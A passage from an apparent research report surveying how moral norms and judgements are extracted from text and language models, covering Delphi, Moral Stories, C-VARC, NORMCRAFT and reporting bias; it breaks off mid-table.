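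The scores are also easy to manipulate. "Harm people" scores −0.058, while "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scores 0.019. The adjectives describe the victims and, if anything, make the act worse, but they raise the score because they resemble words used to express approval.

Schramowski and colleagues also retrained the network on different collections of text to see how moral attitudes vary. The five most positive acts included becoming a good parent in news from 1987, and going to work and going to school in news from 2008 and 2009. This is an appealing way to study a period's values, but some of the results cannot come from the texts. In a collection of religious books and national constitutions, "travel to Germany" ranked second, although the words "travel" and "Germany" never appear together within two consecutive sentences. The score presumably reflects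 the network's earlier training, or chance. Someone who used these scores as a system's moral knowledge would have no passage to check them against.

### Verdicts that news reports imply

Reporters rarely write that somebody acted wrongly. They can still convey a verdict by choosing which events to report and whom to show as the victim. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MOKA*, set out to extract these implied judgements. They collected 474 news articles from 63 American outlets, with three articles from outlets of different political leanings for each story. Annotators marked 5,494 events in them, recording the following for each:

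- Agent: whoever performs the action or makes it possible.
- Patient: whoever the action helps or harms, even if the sentence does not mention them.
- Event: the phrase that describes the action, and the single word in it, called the trigger, that best identifies it.
- Morality: one or more of ten labels, in the pairs care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. The pairs come from Moral Foundations Theory, a theory in social psychology.
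- Status: actual, intended or speculative, which lets the collection include some events that had not happened.

One sentence in the collection reports that the Defense of Marriage Act, an American law on same-sex marriage, was invalidated. The annotators recorded care and fairness towards same-sex couples, although the sentence never mentions them. "Invalidated" sounds harmful, so a word list might well label it that way. To label the sentence correctly, a program needs information about what the law did.

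Annotators recorded the morality that the author seemed to imply, as it applied to the patient. A court ruling can therefore be labelled as harm to one group and care for another, and averaging the two labels would hide that difference. The labels are also not moral judgements. A fair prison sentence harms the prisoner, but that doesn't mean the judge did wrong.

People found the task hard too. Two annotators independently labelled 17% of the articles, and Zhang and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.77 on agents, 0.67 on morality, 0.64 on patients and 0.59 on status. Negation caused some of the disagreements. In "the president hesitated to sign the bill", one annotator might mark the hesitation as the event and another the failure to sign.

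Zhang and colleagues then built a system, also called MOKA, by adding two sources of moral knowledge to a fairly small language model: a lexicon of 891 moral words and a bank of cases that people have already judged. For each passage, the system retrieves the three most similar cases from the bank. They compared several versions of the system with others, including gpt-3.5-turbo, which was then the model behind ChatGPT.

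| Task (scores out of 100) | gpt-3.5-turbo, given examples | Best other system | Best version of MOKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the pair of moral labels | 46.9 | 63.6 | 65.3 |
| Find the trigger word | 32.1 | 46.2 | 48.1 |
| Choose among the ten labels | 38.1 | 54.2 | 58.5 |
| Name the agent exactly | 34.2 | 49.2 | 49.5 |
| Name the patient exactly | 20.1 | 30.8 | 31.6 |

The last column slightly overstates MOKA's performance, because no single version achieved all five scores. The added knowledge helped most with choosing labels and hardly at all with naming the people involved. Even the best version gave an exact match for the patient less than a third of the time, although the system already had the phrase describing the event. That is a serious weakness, because judging whether an act was wrong requires knowing who it affected. These scores are dated, and gpt-3.5-turbo's in particular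 are a poor guide to what a current language model would achieve.

A better extractor would still reproduce editors' choices. Centrist outlets used the least moral language, but outlets of every leaning reported more events in which someone on the right harmed someone on the left than the reverse. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as selective reporting. The articles alone cannot show how much of the pattern comes from selection and how much from the events themselves, but a program that used them to learn who tends to do harm would learn the pattern in either case.

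### Stories written to teach

Lenat's objection to learning common sense from books was that authors leave out what every reader knows. Stories for young children are a partial exception, because their authors are trying to teach that knowledge. *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, shows two boys in everyday situations, where Gallant behaves properly and Goofus does not.

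In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from *Goofus and Gallant* strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They labelled every sentence about Gallant as normative, meaning that it fits social expectations, and every sentence about Goofus as non-normative. Labelling took very little effort because the cartoonists had already made the moral judgements.

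Frazier and colleagues trained BERT, a language model of the time, on half of the sentences and tested it on the other half. Training raised its accuracy from 61.4% to 90.8%. Twenty people who tried the same task scored 81.8%, but this does not show that BERT understood manners better than they did. BERT had been trained on almost 700 labelled sentences from the same strip, and the people were told to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising, which is slightly different from whether it is proper.

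Frazier and colleagues tested whether what the models had learned applied to other stories, using plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for writers, and summaries of science fiction. They report adequate results without further training, and results nearly as good as on the comics after a little more. But they had first discarded the sentences on which their five labellers disagreed too much, 345 of 900 from *Plotto* and 355 of 800 from the science fiction, so the test mostly left out the hard cases. They also acknowledge that the strip teaches specifically American values. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) has since added the pictures to the text, so that programs can learn from both.

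Stories can also teach a program how to act. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) introduced Quixote, a system by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison meant to make up for the lack of a "user manual" for being human. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl explain how it works in *Learning from Stories*. Quixote takes many stories about the same task, groups sentences with similar meanings into events, and discards sentences that fit no group. It works out the orders in which the events can occur, then arranges the stories in a tree, where each path from the root is one acceptable way to do the task. A simulated agent then learns by trial and error, earning points whenever it moves along a branch.

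Harrison and colleagues tested this in Pharmacy World, a simple simulated town where the agent has to bring medicine home. It can get money at the bank, ask for a prescription at the clinic or the doctor's office, and buy the medicine, or steal what it needs. The agent earned up to 10 points for each event that advanced a story, depending on how many stories included that event, and lost one point for every other state. After 200,000 practice runs, it obtained a prescription, withdrew money, paid for the strong medicine and went home. If both medical examinations failed, it bought the weak medicine instead.

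Viewers then compared recordings of the Quixote agent with recordings of an agent that earned points only for bringing medicine home. They found the Quixote agent more humanlike in 74 of 108 comparisons, chose the other agent in 20, and saw no difference in 14.

However, the experiment left out most of the extraction. Harrison and colleagues wrote all 213 stories themselves, made every one an example of acceptable behaviour, and matched the events to the agent's actions by hand, so the program could safely treat frequent events as important. In stories from the web, writers might not mention paying because it is obvious, and a common misdeed would earn more points than a rare kindness. The agent also never acquires a norm against theft. It loses a point for stealing the medicine, as it would for any other detour.

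Riedl acknowledged these limits at the time, explaining in WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values* that the stories had clear right and wrong answers and that artificial intelligence could not yet truly understand novels and films.

Extracting the general lesson from a story is a different problem. Children who hear *The Tortoise and the Hare* often remember the hare's nap and miss the point about persistence. Zhaozheng Alice Jin (2019), in *The moral of the story Is*, built MAXIM, an addition to the Genesis story system, to get past such details. MAXIM takes as input a fable and an account of somebody's past experience. It infers what the characters feel and why their feelings change, and uses this to identify the moral challenge. Then it aligns the two stories by their emotional states and drops the details they do not share.

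MAXIM compared *Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer* with a story called *The Math Aficionado* and produced the lesson "It's ok if you are different because Valuable Rudolph is different." The lesson correctly omits the red nose but still mentions Rudolph. Comparing stories is a sensible way to generalise, because a second story shows which details the lesson doesn't need. However, somebody has to supply a suitable second story for each fable.

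Language models have made this task much easier. Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a sequence of prompts to have GPT-4 and similar models state the morals of folktales, novels, films, news stories and personal stories from social media. They checked the results with automatic measures and human raters, and found that the models came close to human interpretations. These sources already cover a much wider range than Riedl thought possible in 2016. But the moral of a story is what its author seems to believe, so a program that collects morals still has to decide what to do when authors disagree.

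### Anecdotes with a vote attached

On some internet forums, people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Dataset builders can collect a detailed situation and an explicit verdict together, so they don't have to infer either from emotional words. The best-known collection is Scruples, by Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), which contains community judgements on about 32,000 real-life anecdotes. Zhang and colleagues list it among the moral datasets that draw on Reddit.

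The verdicts come from forum users who choose to vote. These voters may differ from the general population in age, country and temperament, and collecting more anecdotes will not correct for that. Even a representative vote would show only what most people believe, which *Justifiability and AI* distinguishes from what is right.

Voters also hear only one side. If Nadia posts about the ladder, she may mention her two busy weekends and forget that her neighbour asked for it back twice. The voters may judge her account reasonably and still be wrong about what she did. A program that learns from her post and their verdict will then learn to judge keeping a borrowed ladder leniently.

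The choice of anecdotes also distorts the collection. Zhang and colleagues found that fairness and cheating take up a larger share of social media than of news, which they connect with forums devoted to personal wrongdoing. People usually ask strangers for a verdict when they are unsure or in an argument, so the posts contain many disputes about who owes what to whom and few acts that everyone condemns, such as burning down a neighbour's shed.

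## Collecting judgements from people and from language models

Forum users vote on whatever anecdotes other people choose to post. A builder who needs knowledge about a particular subject can instead pay people to write norms and verdicts in a set format, or prompt a language model to write them. Both methods produce items much faster than a few experts could, but it is less clear how much a program can do with the results.

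### Rules and stories by crowd workers

Crowd workers do small paid tasks online, often through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Social Chemistry 101 (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of rules of thumb that crowd workers wrote about everyday situations, each with an action and a judgement on it. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the format with somebody who reminds a coworker to pay for the car he crashed into. The rule of thumb is that if you crash into someone's car, you should pay for the repairs. The judgement is "You should", and another label assigns the case to fairness. The worker has inferred the verdict and generalised from one car to any car, two of the steps that are hard for extraction programs.

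A rule of thumb doesn't show what happens when people keep it or break it. Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Stories*, therefore had workers write stories of exactly seven sentences, each with its own job. One of the stories is about a man walking his dog:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Norm | People should keep their pets on a leash. |
| Situation | James takes his energetic border collie on long walks. |
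| Intention | He wants to tire her out so that she is calm at home. |
| Moral action | He walks her on the leash for an hour. |
| Moral consequence | She flops on the floor, exhausted. |
| Immoral action | He lets her off the leash to run around. |
| Immoral consequence | She jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control. |

Workers chose one of three norms from Social Chemistry 101 and wrote a story about it. Both actions in the story had to achieve the character's intention, and neither could include words such as "steal" or "assaulted", which a program could use to guess the verdict without understanding the story. Over about twelve weeks in 2020, 130 people contributed to the finished collection. Emelin and colleagues kept 12,000 of roughly 14,000 stories.

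These stories state an alternative outright, which the other texts in this report seldom do. PERSONATE had to infer that Amy could have taken the ball, while here a worker has written what James could have done instead and what would have followed. But each story has only one alternative, and it always serves the same intention, so James's story leaves out the option of keeping the dog at home. The format also has no slot for conditions, such as the field being empty, in which case letting the dog run would probably have harmed nobody.

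The consequences are lopsided too, because the workers nearly always wrote pleasant endings for moral actions and unpleasant ones for immoral actions. Emelin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model of the time, to tell the two kinds of action apart. It was right 79–84% of the time when given only the action, 87–92% when also given the norm, 98–99% when given the action and its consequence, and 99% when given the whole story. Once it had the consequence, it only had to recognise a pleasant ending. Emelin and colleagues consider the pattern mostly true to life, but a program that learned about consequences from these stories would predict that honesty almost always turns out well, and would be badly prepared for a case in which somebody loses their job for keeping a promise.

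### How far this escapes hand-coding

Like Holmes and Winston writing the theft rule, a worker who writes about James's dog is typing in something they already know. But the worker doesn't need to know logic or use the same terms as everyone else, so a builder can hire a hundred people at once. Contributors to Moral Stories averaged about 90 finished stories each. Crowd work makes hand-coding cheaper and removes the need for experts, but a person still writes every item.

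The researchers also make choices that shape the whole collection. Emelin and colleagues decided on the seven parts, left out controversial norms and gave workers feedback on their stories. The workers were a narrow group, with 98.5% living in the United States and 77% white. For Social Chemistry 101, the figures were 94% and 89%. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, add that much of the material in both collections originally came from a single Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A crowd can give a collection one point of view without anybody having decided on it, whereas Winston knew he was taking sides when he wrote rules for two different readers of the Estonian cyber conflict.

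Crowd work would require less hand-coding if a program could learn from these items how to judge situations that no worker had described. Delphi was an attempt to build such a program.

### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million judgements that is separate from NormBank, the collection of frames. They assembled it from five earlier collections: Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories, Scruples, ETHICS (a set of short ethical scenarios), and a set of social media posts labelled for offensiveness. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, explain that templates turned this material into questions and answers.

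The starting point was UNICORN, a language model with 11 billion parameters that already answered common-sense questions. Training of this kind raises the probability that the model gives to the human answer. If *s*ₙ is the *n*th situation and *j*ₙ is the judgement a person gave, the training program adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

Suppose a worker judged an act "wrong". If the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.5, the item adds 0.69 to the loss, and if the probability rises to 0.9, it adds only 0.11. The loss falls as the model gives the worker's answer a higher probability, but the formula has no term for whether the model has a reason for its answer or applies the same principle to two cases.

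Delphi answers yes-or-no questions and also gives short verdicts in its own words, which can change sensibly when a few words are added:

| Situation | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|
| Killing a bear | It's wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | It's OK |
| Killing a bear to please a child | It's wrong |
| Throwing a ball | It's okay |
| Throwing a metal ball | It's dangerous |
| Throwing a meatball | It's rude |

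Delphi judged 92.8% of unseen Norm Bank examples correctly, against 60.2% for GPT-3. This is good evidence that Delphi did more than memorize its training examples. But the test examples came from the same collections as the training examples and were written by similar workers in similar words. GPT-3, unlike Delphi, was not trained on Norm Bank examples. The comparison also used early language models, so it is no guide to current ones.

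Delphi did less well on Jin and colleagues' cases about breaking rules, where a later version, Delphi++, was barely more accurate than a program that always answered "no". Jiang and colleagues acknowledge pervasive biases and inconsistencies, many of them revealed by the more than four million queries the public sent to an online demonstration. Ambiguous wording is another problem. The first version rated "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than "stabbing someone over a cheeseburger". We can't tell whether that is a mistake, because the cheeseburger in the first phrase could be either the weapon or the victim's food.

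A later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, it presents the Norm Bank as a record of what the participants thought, not as a standard of conduct that anyone should use. They also cite its finding that training on the Norm Bank does not eliminate social bias, even though the collection includes offensive posts labelled as such.

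### The critique of Delphi and the replies

Talat and colleagues think that systems like Delphi are unsafe "at any accuracy". Some of their objections are about the data. Delphi outputs "It's bad" for drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is sound health advice but hardly a moral judgement. It gives the same answer, "you shouldn't", about drinking coffee to Mormons and to pregnant women, although the rule is presumably religious in the first case and medical in the second. "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about what I want, what will help me reach my goals, or what the rules require, and only the last is about ethics. A program that stores all of these as moral knowledge may produce judgements that blame people for being ill.

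They also object that a phrase such as "stealing money if you are bored" leaves out who is stealing, from whom and what happens next. This matters because small differences in presentation can change people's answers. In one experiment they cite, participants chose differently in a moral dilemma when they acted it out in virtual reality than when they read it.

Even with perfect data, a model trained this way can at best reproduce what a particular population thought at a particular time. Talat and colleagues argue that ethics develops through debate and dissent, which an average of existing opinions can't replace. A model trained on a poll taken just before a society abandoned some cruel custom would have learned to treat the reformers' answers as errors. Talat and colleagues also argue that a verdict such as "It's wrong" is an instruction about how to act, even if the model's makers call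 it a prediction. And a program can't be held responsible when its verdict is mistaken.

Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi as a descriptive system, one that predicts how people would judge a situation. They base the approach on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed working upwards from the moral judgements of many people. Twenty years later, he added principles of justice that work downwards. In his method, reflective equilibrium, you sometimes change a principle to fit common moral sense and sometimes reject a popular belief because it is unjust. Delphi covers only the upward half, and Jiang and colleagues call it a first step.

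This reply concedes a lot, because on Rawls's account popular judgements can be wrong, and Delphi has no component that could discover when they are. The claim that Delphi is descriptive also fits poorly with the wording of its answers, which are verdicts such as "It's wrong" rather than descriptions such as "Most of the American workers we asked would call this wrong." A builder who stores judgements could avoid much of this problem by recording who gave each one, and when.

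Jiang and colleagues' stronger argument is practical. Computer systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applications, and regulators and human supervisors can't check every decision. Leaving moral knowledge out doesn't make these systems neutral, since GPT-3 without moral training judged badly. They also show that Delphi, though imperfect, can help other programs with tasks such as detecting hate speech from a few examples. Talat and colleagues reject this argument's assumption that automated moral decisions are inevitable. They would rather researchers worked on current uses of technology and kept people involved in the decisions. The two groups therefore disagree partly about how much choice society still has, and improving Delphi's accuracy would not settle that.

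### Why extra examples may not help

Liu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that collecting more examples would be enough to fix the problem with Delphi. They compared moral classification with sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a review is positive or negative. For each task, they trained BERT on steadily larger sets, from 1,000 to 210,000 examples, and tested it on examples it had not seen. Accuracy rose towards 100% on sentiment, but it did not improve on moral labels from Social Chemistry 101 and improved only slightly on a second moral dataset.

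Liu and colleagues' explanation is that language models learn which words occur in similar surroundings, while moral similarity often depends on something the words do not show. They call this mismatch the pragmatic dilemma. For example, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" have almost nothing in common as sentences, but Social Chemistry 101 gives both the same moral label, for subverting authority. Learning to judge the first gives a model little help in judging the second.

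They also looked for the training examples behind each new judgement, using two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, which they had trained on moral judgements. For each test situation, they did the following:

1. Draw a random sample of training situations.
2. Score each one by how closely the model's internal representation of it resembles that of the test situation, multiplied by how well the model has learned its judgement.
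3. Split the sample into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half.
4. Check whether the model is readier to give the test situation the judgements of the high-scoring half.

It was more likely to do so in 97–99.8% of cases. If the judgements work this way, a model's judgement of Nadia taking a hose to put out a burning bin will depend on whether its training included similar emergencies. This would also explain why Delphi scored so well on the Norm Bank, where a new example usually closely resembles others, and so poorly on unusual exceptions.

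The evidence has weaknesses. People reason from similar cases too, so the second result is not a fault in itself. The flat accuracy curve is more worrying, but inconsistent labels could have caused it, since one annotator may see secret smoking as disobedience and another as disloyalty. Liu and colleagues reply that BERT learned some of its moral training sets almost perfectly, so difficulty can't be the main cause. But a neural network can memorise inconsistent labels, so they could still be the cause. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may have been trained on cases similar to almost any everyday case.

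### Verdicts without human labels

Language models read an enormous amount about right and wrong before anybody trains them on moral examples. Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether this is enough. They used base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to behave as assistants, and a method called internal coherence maximisation, which Wen and colleagues published in 2025. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together according to the model itself. In outline, the score for a set of labels is:

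score = Σ log P(labelᵢ | claimᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − penalty for contradictions

For example, labelling "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" as false makes it easier to predict that "You should tell your boss before you leave" is true. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few claims.
2. Pick a claim and propose a label for it in the light of the others.
3. Repair any contradictions, such as A being more pleasant than B and B more pleasant than A.
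4. Keep the change if the score improves. Occasionally keep it even if the score gets worse, so that the search does not get stuck.

The search uses no human labels. Alizadeh and colleagues applied it to four open models and a sample of 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, and the labels it produced matched people's at least 81% of the time for every model. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, had done barely better than chance when asked directly. For three of the four models, further training on the model's own labels worked slightly better than training on human labels.

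The gains were uneven on the ETHICS scenarios:

| Model | Everyday morality, before and after | Which experience is more pleasant, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% → 86% | 52% → 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% → 96% | 49% → 60% |

The task in the last column comes from the utilitarian part of ETHICS, where the model compares two outcomes. A much larger Llama model reached 82% on it. The small models' weak scores matter here because a program that considers alternatives has to compare outcomes all the time.

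Alizadeh and colleagues also used a bias test from the Delphi project, which combines 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people. The base models were wrong 12% of the time, the versions trained as assistants 10%, and the new method 4%. Some of these errors may be accurate descriptions of the law, such as when a model denies that people in a dictatorship "have the right" to leave their country. All the models did better when the statement said that people *should* have the right, which fits this explanation, although Alizadeh and colleagues take it as a sign that the models have learned to oppose bias in principle.

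Coherence alone can't show that a set of judgements is right, since the moral code of a deeply unjust society could also be coherent. In these four models, the most coherent set is close to what English-speaking annotators think, as its agreement with their labels shows. Some of the test items may also have been in the models' training text, because both collections were public when the developers gathered it. The search produces true-or-false labels without reasons for them.

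### Rules that models write

Other projects have models write the norms. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) assembled 257,609 rules of thumb for China in *C-VARC*. They first divided China's twelve official "core socialist values", such as patriotism and civility, into 50 narrower ones. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, then selected 71,411 suitable rules from Social Chemistry 101 and another English collection. It extracted 190,678 more from Chinese sources, including a question-and-answer site and the *People's Daily*.

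Forty annotators checked 36,000 of the rules, two people per rule, and agreed closely. They removed 1,980 (5.5%) as irrelevant to the chosen values and rewrote others. Language models then helped review the rest, using the annotators' decisions as examples. By subtraction, this second review removed about 1,000 of the remaining 226,000 rules (0.4%). The human sample was not purely random, so the two rates need not match, but a gap this wide suggests that several thousand irrelevant rules are still in the collection.

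The annotators also had to correct any rule that conflicted with the official values. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not claim to represent everyone in China. In a test of sensitive topics, five Chinese annotators chose the C-VARC answer on politics 86% of the time, while seven language models averaged 57%. A builder who uses the rules therefore also adopts a political framework.

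C-VARC also shows that a large collection of rules can contain many conflicts. Wu and colleagues found 80,901 pairs of rules in it that cover similar matters but conflict. A model then wrote five dilemmas for each pair. When 17 language models tried 10,998 of the dilemmas, at least two models disagreed on 65% of them. Some disagreement is likely with 17 models, but the number of conflicting pairs is a problem for anyone who wants to use the rules directly, because the collection includes no guidance on which rule should take priority.

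*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these systems, produces norms for the situation at hand instead of storing a long list. It divides the work between two language models. The generator reads a situation and writes the norms that apply, and the responder reads the situation and the norms and writes the answer.

The generator's training started from 610 cultural norms from 124 countries and regions, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned into 1,290 scenarios. In some scenarios a person has not yet acted, in others the person keeps the norm, and in others the person breaks it. The generator had to recover the norm from each scenario. This teaches it to distinguish what people do from what they ought to do, which a program can easily fail to learn from descriptions of behaviour alone.

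Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the generator could infer the norm behind 1,000 of the Moral Stories. Another language model rated how well each answer matched the worker's norm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The generator scored 0.80 before training and 0.83 after it, but the untrained version reached 0.85 when its prompt included three worked examples. Current models can evidently do this task well with little help. The task is easier than inferring a norm from real life, though, because each story gives both a good and a bad way to reach the same goal. For example, few norms fit a story in which James could have used the leash and was wrong to let the dog run.

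### Predicting everyday approval

The best evidence that language models already have this knowledge comes from Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 places to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus. Each of 555 Americans rated how appropriate the behaviour was, from 0 to 9, in 50 scenarios chosen at random. The researchers then asked four language models to estimate the average ratings, and measured how far each model's estimates and each person's ratings were from the true averages.

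| Model | Average error, in points | Share of people with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The people could only give whole numbers. With the models' estimates rounded in the same way, the models still beat 96.0–99.6% of them.

The comparison also favours the models in another way, because they had to predict the average while people gave their own ratings. Suppose half of the participants rate whistling on a bus at 2 and the other half at 6. The average is 4, so a model that guesses 4 is exactly right, while every participant is counted as two points out despite having made no mistake. Strimling and colleagues argue that people who rate appropriateness are mainly reporting what they take the shared norm to be. This is plausible for belching in church but less so for flirting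 at a bar. They suggest giving people and models the same task, which would settle whether the difference affects the comparison.

The result is still impressive, but the models misjudged some scenarios. People rated reading in church 6.4 on average, presumably because they thought of hymn books and scripture, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema below 2, while people rated it 4 on average, perhaps because they saw it as the considerate way to talk during a film. The models also tended to be wrong about the same scenarios, with correlations between their errors from 0.29 to 0.60, so averaging their answers would remove only some of the error.

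### Whether the problem is solved

For ordinary conduct in a well-documented society, collecting moral knowledge is now largely unnecessary. Language models can estimate American opinion about everyday behaviour with high accuracy, label moral claims without human help, and write a suitable norm on request. A developer who wants to know whether people mind singing on a bus should probably ask a language model before paying crowd workers.

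But predicting approval is different from having rules that a program can use. Suppose a model estimates that people would give Nadia 2 out of 9 for taking the ladder without asking. The score alone doesn't show which fact is responsible, or what would have to change for the verdict to change. With a good predictor, a program could sensibly find this out by getting scores for many variations of the case. It could also get a score for every option and choose the highest. Somebody still has to supply the options, however, and the description has to include whatever matters. If it leaves out that the neighbour's daughter is waiting on the roof for the ladder, the estimate can't take her into account.

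One answer is to ask the model for the rule as well, but a model that can state a rule does not always act on it, as the refusals to buy flour for an extra cent showed. Wu and colleagues also found that rules helped more when used to write training questions than when taught directly. They had a stronger model write questions based on C-VARC rules and then answer them without seeing the rules. Training on these questions and answers raised Llama 3.1 8B from 62.9% to 66.0% on a Chinese test of morality, while training on questions written from the names of the values alone lowered it to 53.1%. In a separate trial with another model, training on the text of the rules produced only a small and unreliable gain. The rules seem to have helped mainly by making the questions more specific and varied, though Wu and colleagues do not claim to have proved this.

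One comparison in NORMCRAFT tests almost exactly what a generated rule can add to the model that produced it, given that the model must already contain the information. The same 4-billion-parameter model generated the rules and answered the questions. Coverage is the percentage of answers that include at least one norm from the reference list. Faithfulness is the average percentage of the norms in an answer that match the list. SafeWorld and CultureBank are sets of questions about culture.

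| Source of the norms | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld faithfulness | CultureBank coverage | CultureBank faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the 4B model answers directly | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 |
| The same 4B model | 75.4 | 47.3 | 69.8 | 18.9 |
| An untrained 9B model | 72.7 | 43.4 | 67.7 | 18.6 |
| The 9B model after NORMCRAFT training | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 |

The model did far better on SafeWorld when it wrote the norms down first, although this gave it no new information. The step probably works as a reminder. The model can state that visitors to some places should dress modestly, but it leaves this out when somebody asks about sunscreen. The measure exaggerates the benefit, because answers score for mentioning norms and the prompt already contains some. On CultureBank, coverage fell, perhaps partly because a failed attempt to write norms scored zero there, while on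 SafeWorld the responder answered without them.

The advantage of special training is less certain. When two people scored a sample of 50 SafeWorld questions, the untrained 9B generator with a few examples in its prompt reached 75% coverage and the trained one reached 73%, a difference well within the margin of error. Larger responders also tended to gain less, and on a multiple-choice test the largest one got slightly worse.

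A written norm has one clear advantage over a bare verdict, because a person can read it and strike it out before the responder uses it. This only helps if somebody checks, since a mistaken norm can mislead the responder. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot resolve conflicts between norms or show how confident it is in each one. A judgement also needs more than a norm. "You should ask before you borrow a ladder" leaves out Nadia's other options and what would have followed from them.

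## Finding in text what could have happened but did not

Norms leave out people's other options, but writers sometimes mention those options, as when they write that a driver could have braked or that a nurse wishes she had called a doctor sooner. A program that collected enough of these remarks might learn which options people have in common situations and what tends to follow from each. How much it could learn depends on how often writers mention what could have happened but did not.

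### A four-sentence accident report

Suppose a local paper prints this report:

"A delivery van rolled down Mill Lane on Tuesday and hit a parked car. Its driver, Tom, had ignored the handbrake alarm when he got out. Priya, who was driving up the hill, could have braked but swerved onto the pavement. Nobody was hurt."

At least six unrealised events matter here, and they fall into three classes.

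| Class | Unrealised event | Words in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Priya brakes | "could have braked" |
| Stated | Somebody gets hurt | "Nobody was hurt" |
| Hinted | Tom goes back and pulls the handbrake up | "ignored the handbrake alarm" |
| Unstated | Tom turns the front wheels towards the kerb | None |
| Unstated | Priya sounds her horn | None |
| Unstated | Priya hits a child on the pavement | None |

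A program can copy a stated event almost directly from the sentence, but it has to infer a hinted one. "Ignored" implies that Tom could have responded to the alarm. To infer how he would have responded, the program needs information about what handbrake alarms are for.

There is nothing to extract for the unstated events. For example, no words in the text mention the child. "Pavement" may make you think of pedestrians, but you supply them from your own knowledge, and the word would be the same if the pavement had been fenced off for repairs.

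The unstated events often matter most. Whether Priya was reckless depends largely on whether she might have hit somebody, and whether Tom was careless depends partly on how easily he could have turned the wheels. The theft that decided PERSONATE's answer about Amy was also unstated.

### Why writers leave them out

One cause is reporting bias, the gap between how often things occur and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured it in about a trillion words of web text.

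| Mentioned more often | Mentioned less often |
|---|---|
| "murdered": 2,843,529 | "breathed": 725,034 |
| "was late": 368,922 | "was on time": 23,997 |
| Plane crashes: 603,933 | Motorcycle crashes: 269,158 |

In the United States in 2006, there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, even counting every event that damaged a plane. A program that estimated how often crashes happen from how often text mentions them would badly misjudge the danger. Cyc once made a similar mistake when it inferred that everybody born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that time in its knowledge base were famous.

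Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. Writers leave out what readers already know, as Lenat also argued, and they choose subjects that readers will find interesting. Both reasons apply to Mill Lane. Every driver knows that cars have horns, and a reporter with four sentences to fill won't use one to say that nobody sounded a horn.

Nobody can observe an event that did not happen, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson has pointed out, so researchers have no direct record of unrealised events against which to check what writers mention. A camera on Mill Lane would have recorded the van, the car and the swerve, but not what would have happened if Priya had braked. Breathing is easier to check, because if a program underestimates how often people breathe, somebody can count breaths and correct it.

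The number of unrealised events is also unlimited. Tom could have parked ten metres further down, or eleven, or taken the bus to work. No reporter or annotator could list them all, so nobody can measure what share of the unstated events a program has found.

Reporting bias can help a little, because people do mention an unrealised event when they expected it to happen. Gordon and Van Durme describe earlier work by Gordon and Schubert that uses sentences such as "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break." The "but" shows that the writer expected the glass to break, so a program can infer that dropped glasses often do. In the same way, a program could infer from "Nobody was hurt" that runaway vans often hurt people. The method does not help with the horn, because nobody expected it to sound.

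Language models learn from the same text, so they may pick up similar distortions. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) surveys research on how models identify causes in particular situations. Several of the studies it covers found that models label one event as a cause of another when it is not. This may be because writers mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" but rarely point out that two events were unrelated.

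### Words that signal an unrealised event

A program can start by searching for a few kinds of wording that texts use to state that something could have happened but did not. Each kind also appears in sentences that describe no such event.

| Sign | Unrealised event | Same wording, different meaning |
|---|---|---|
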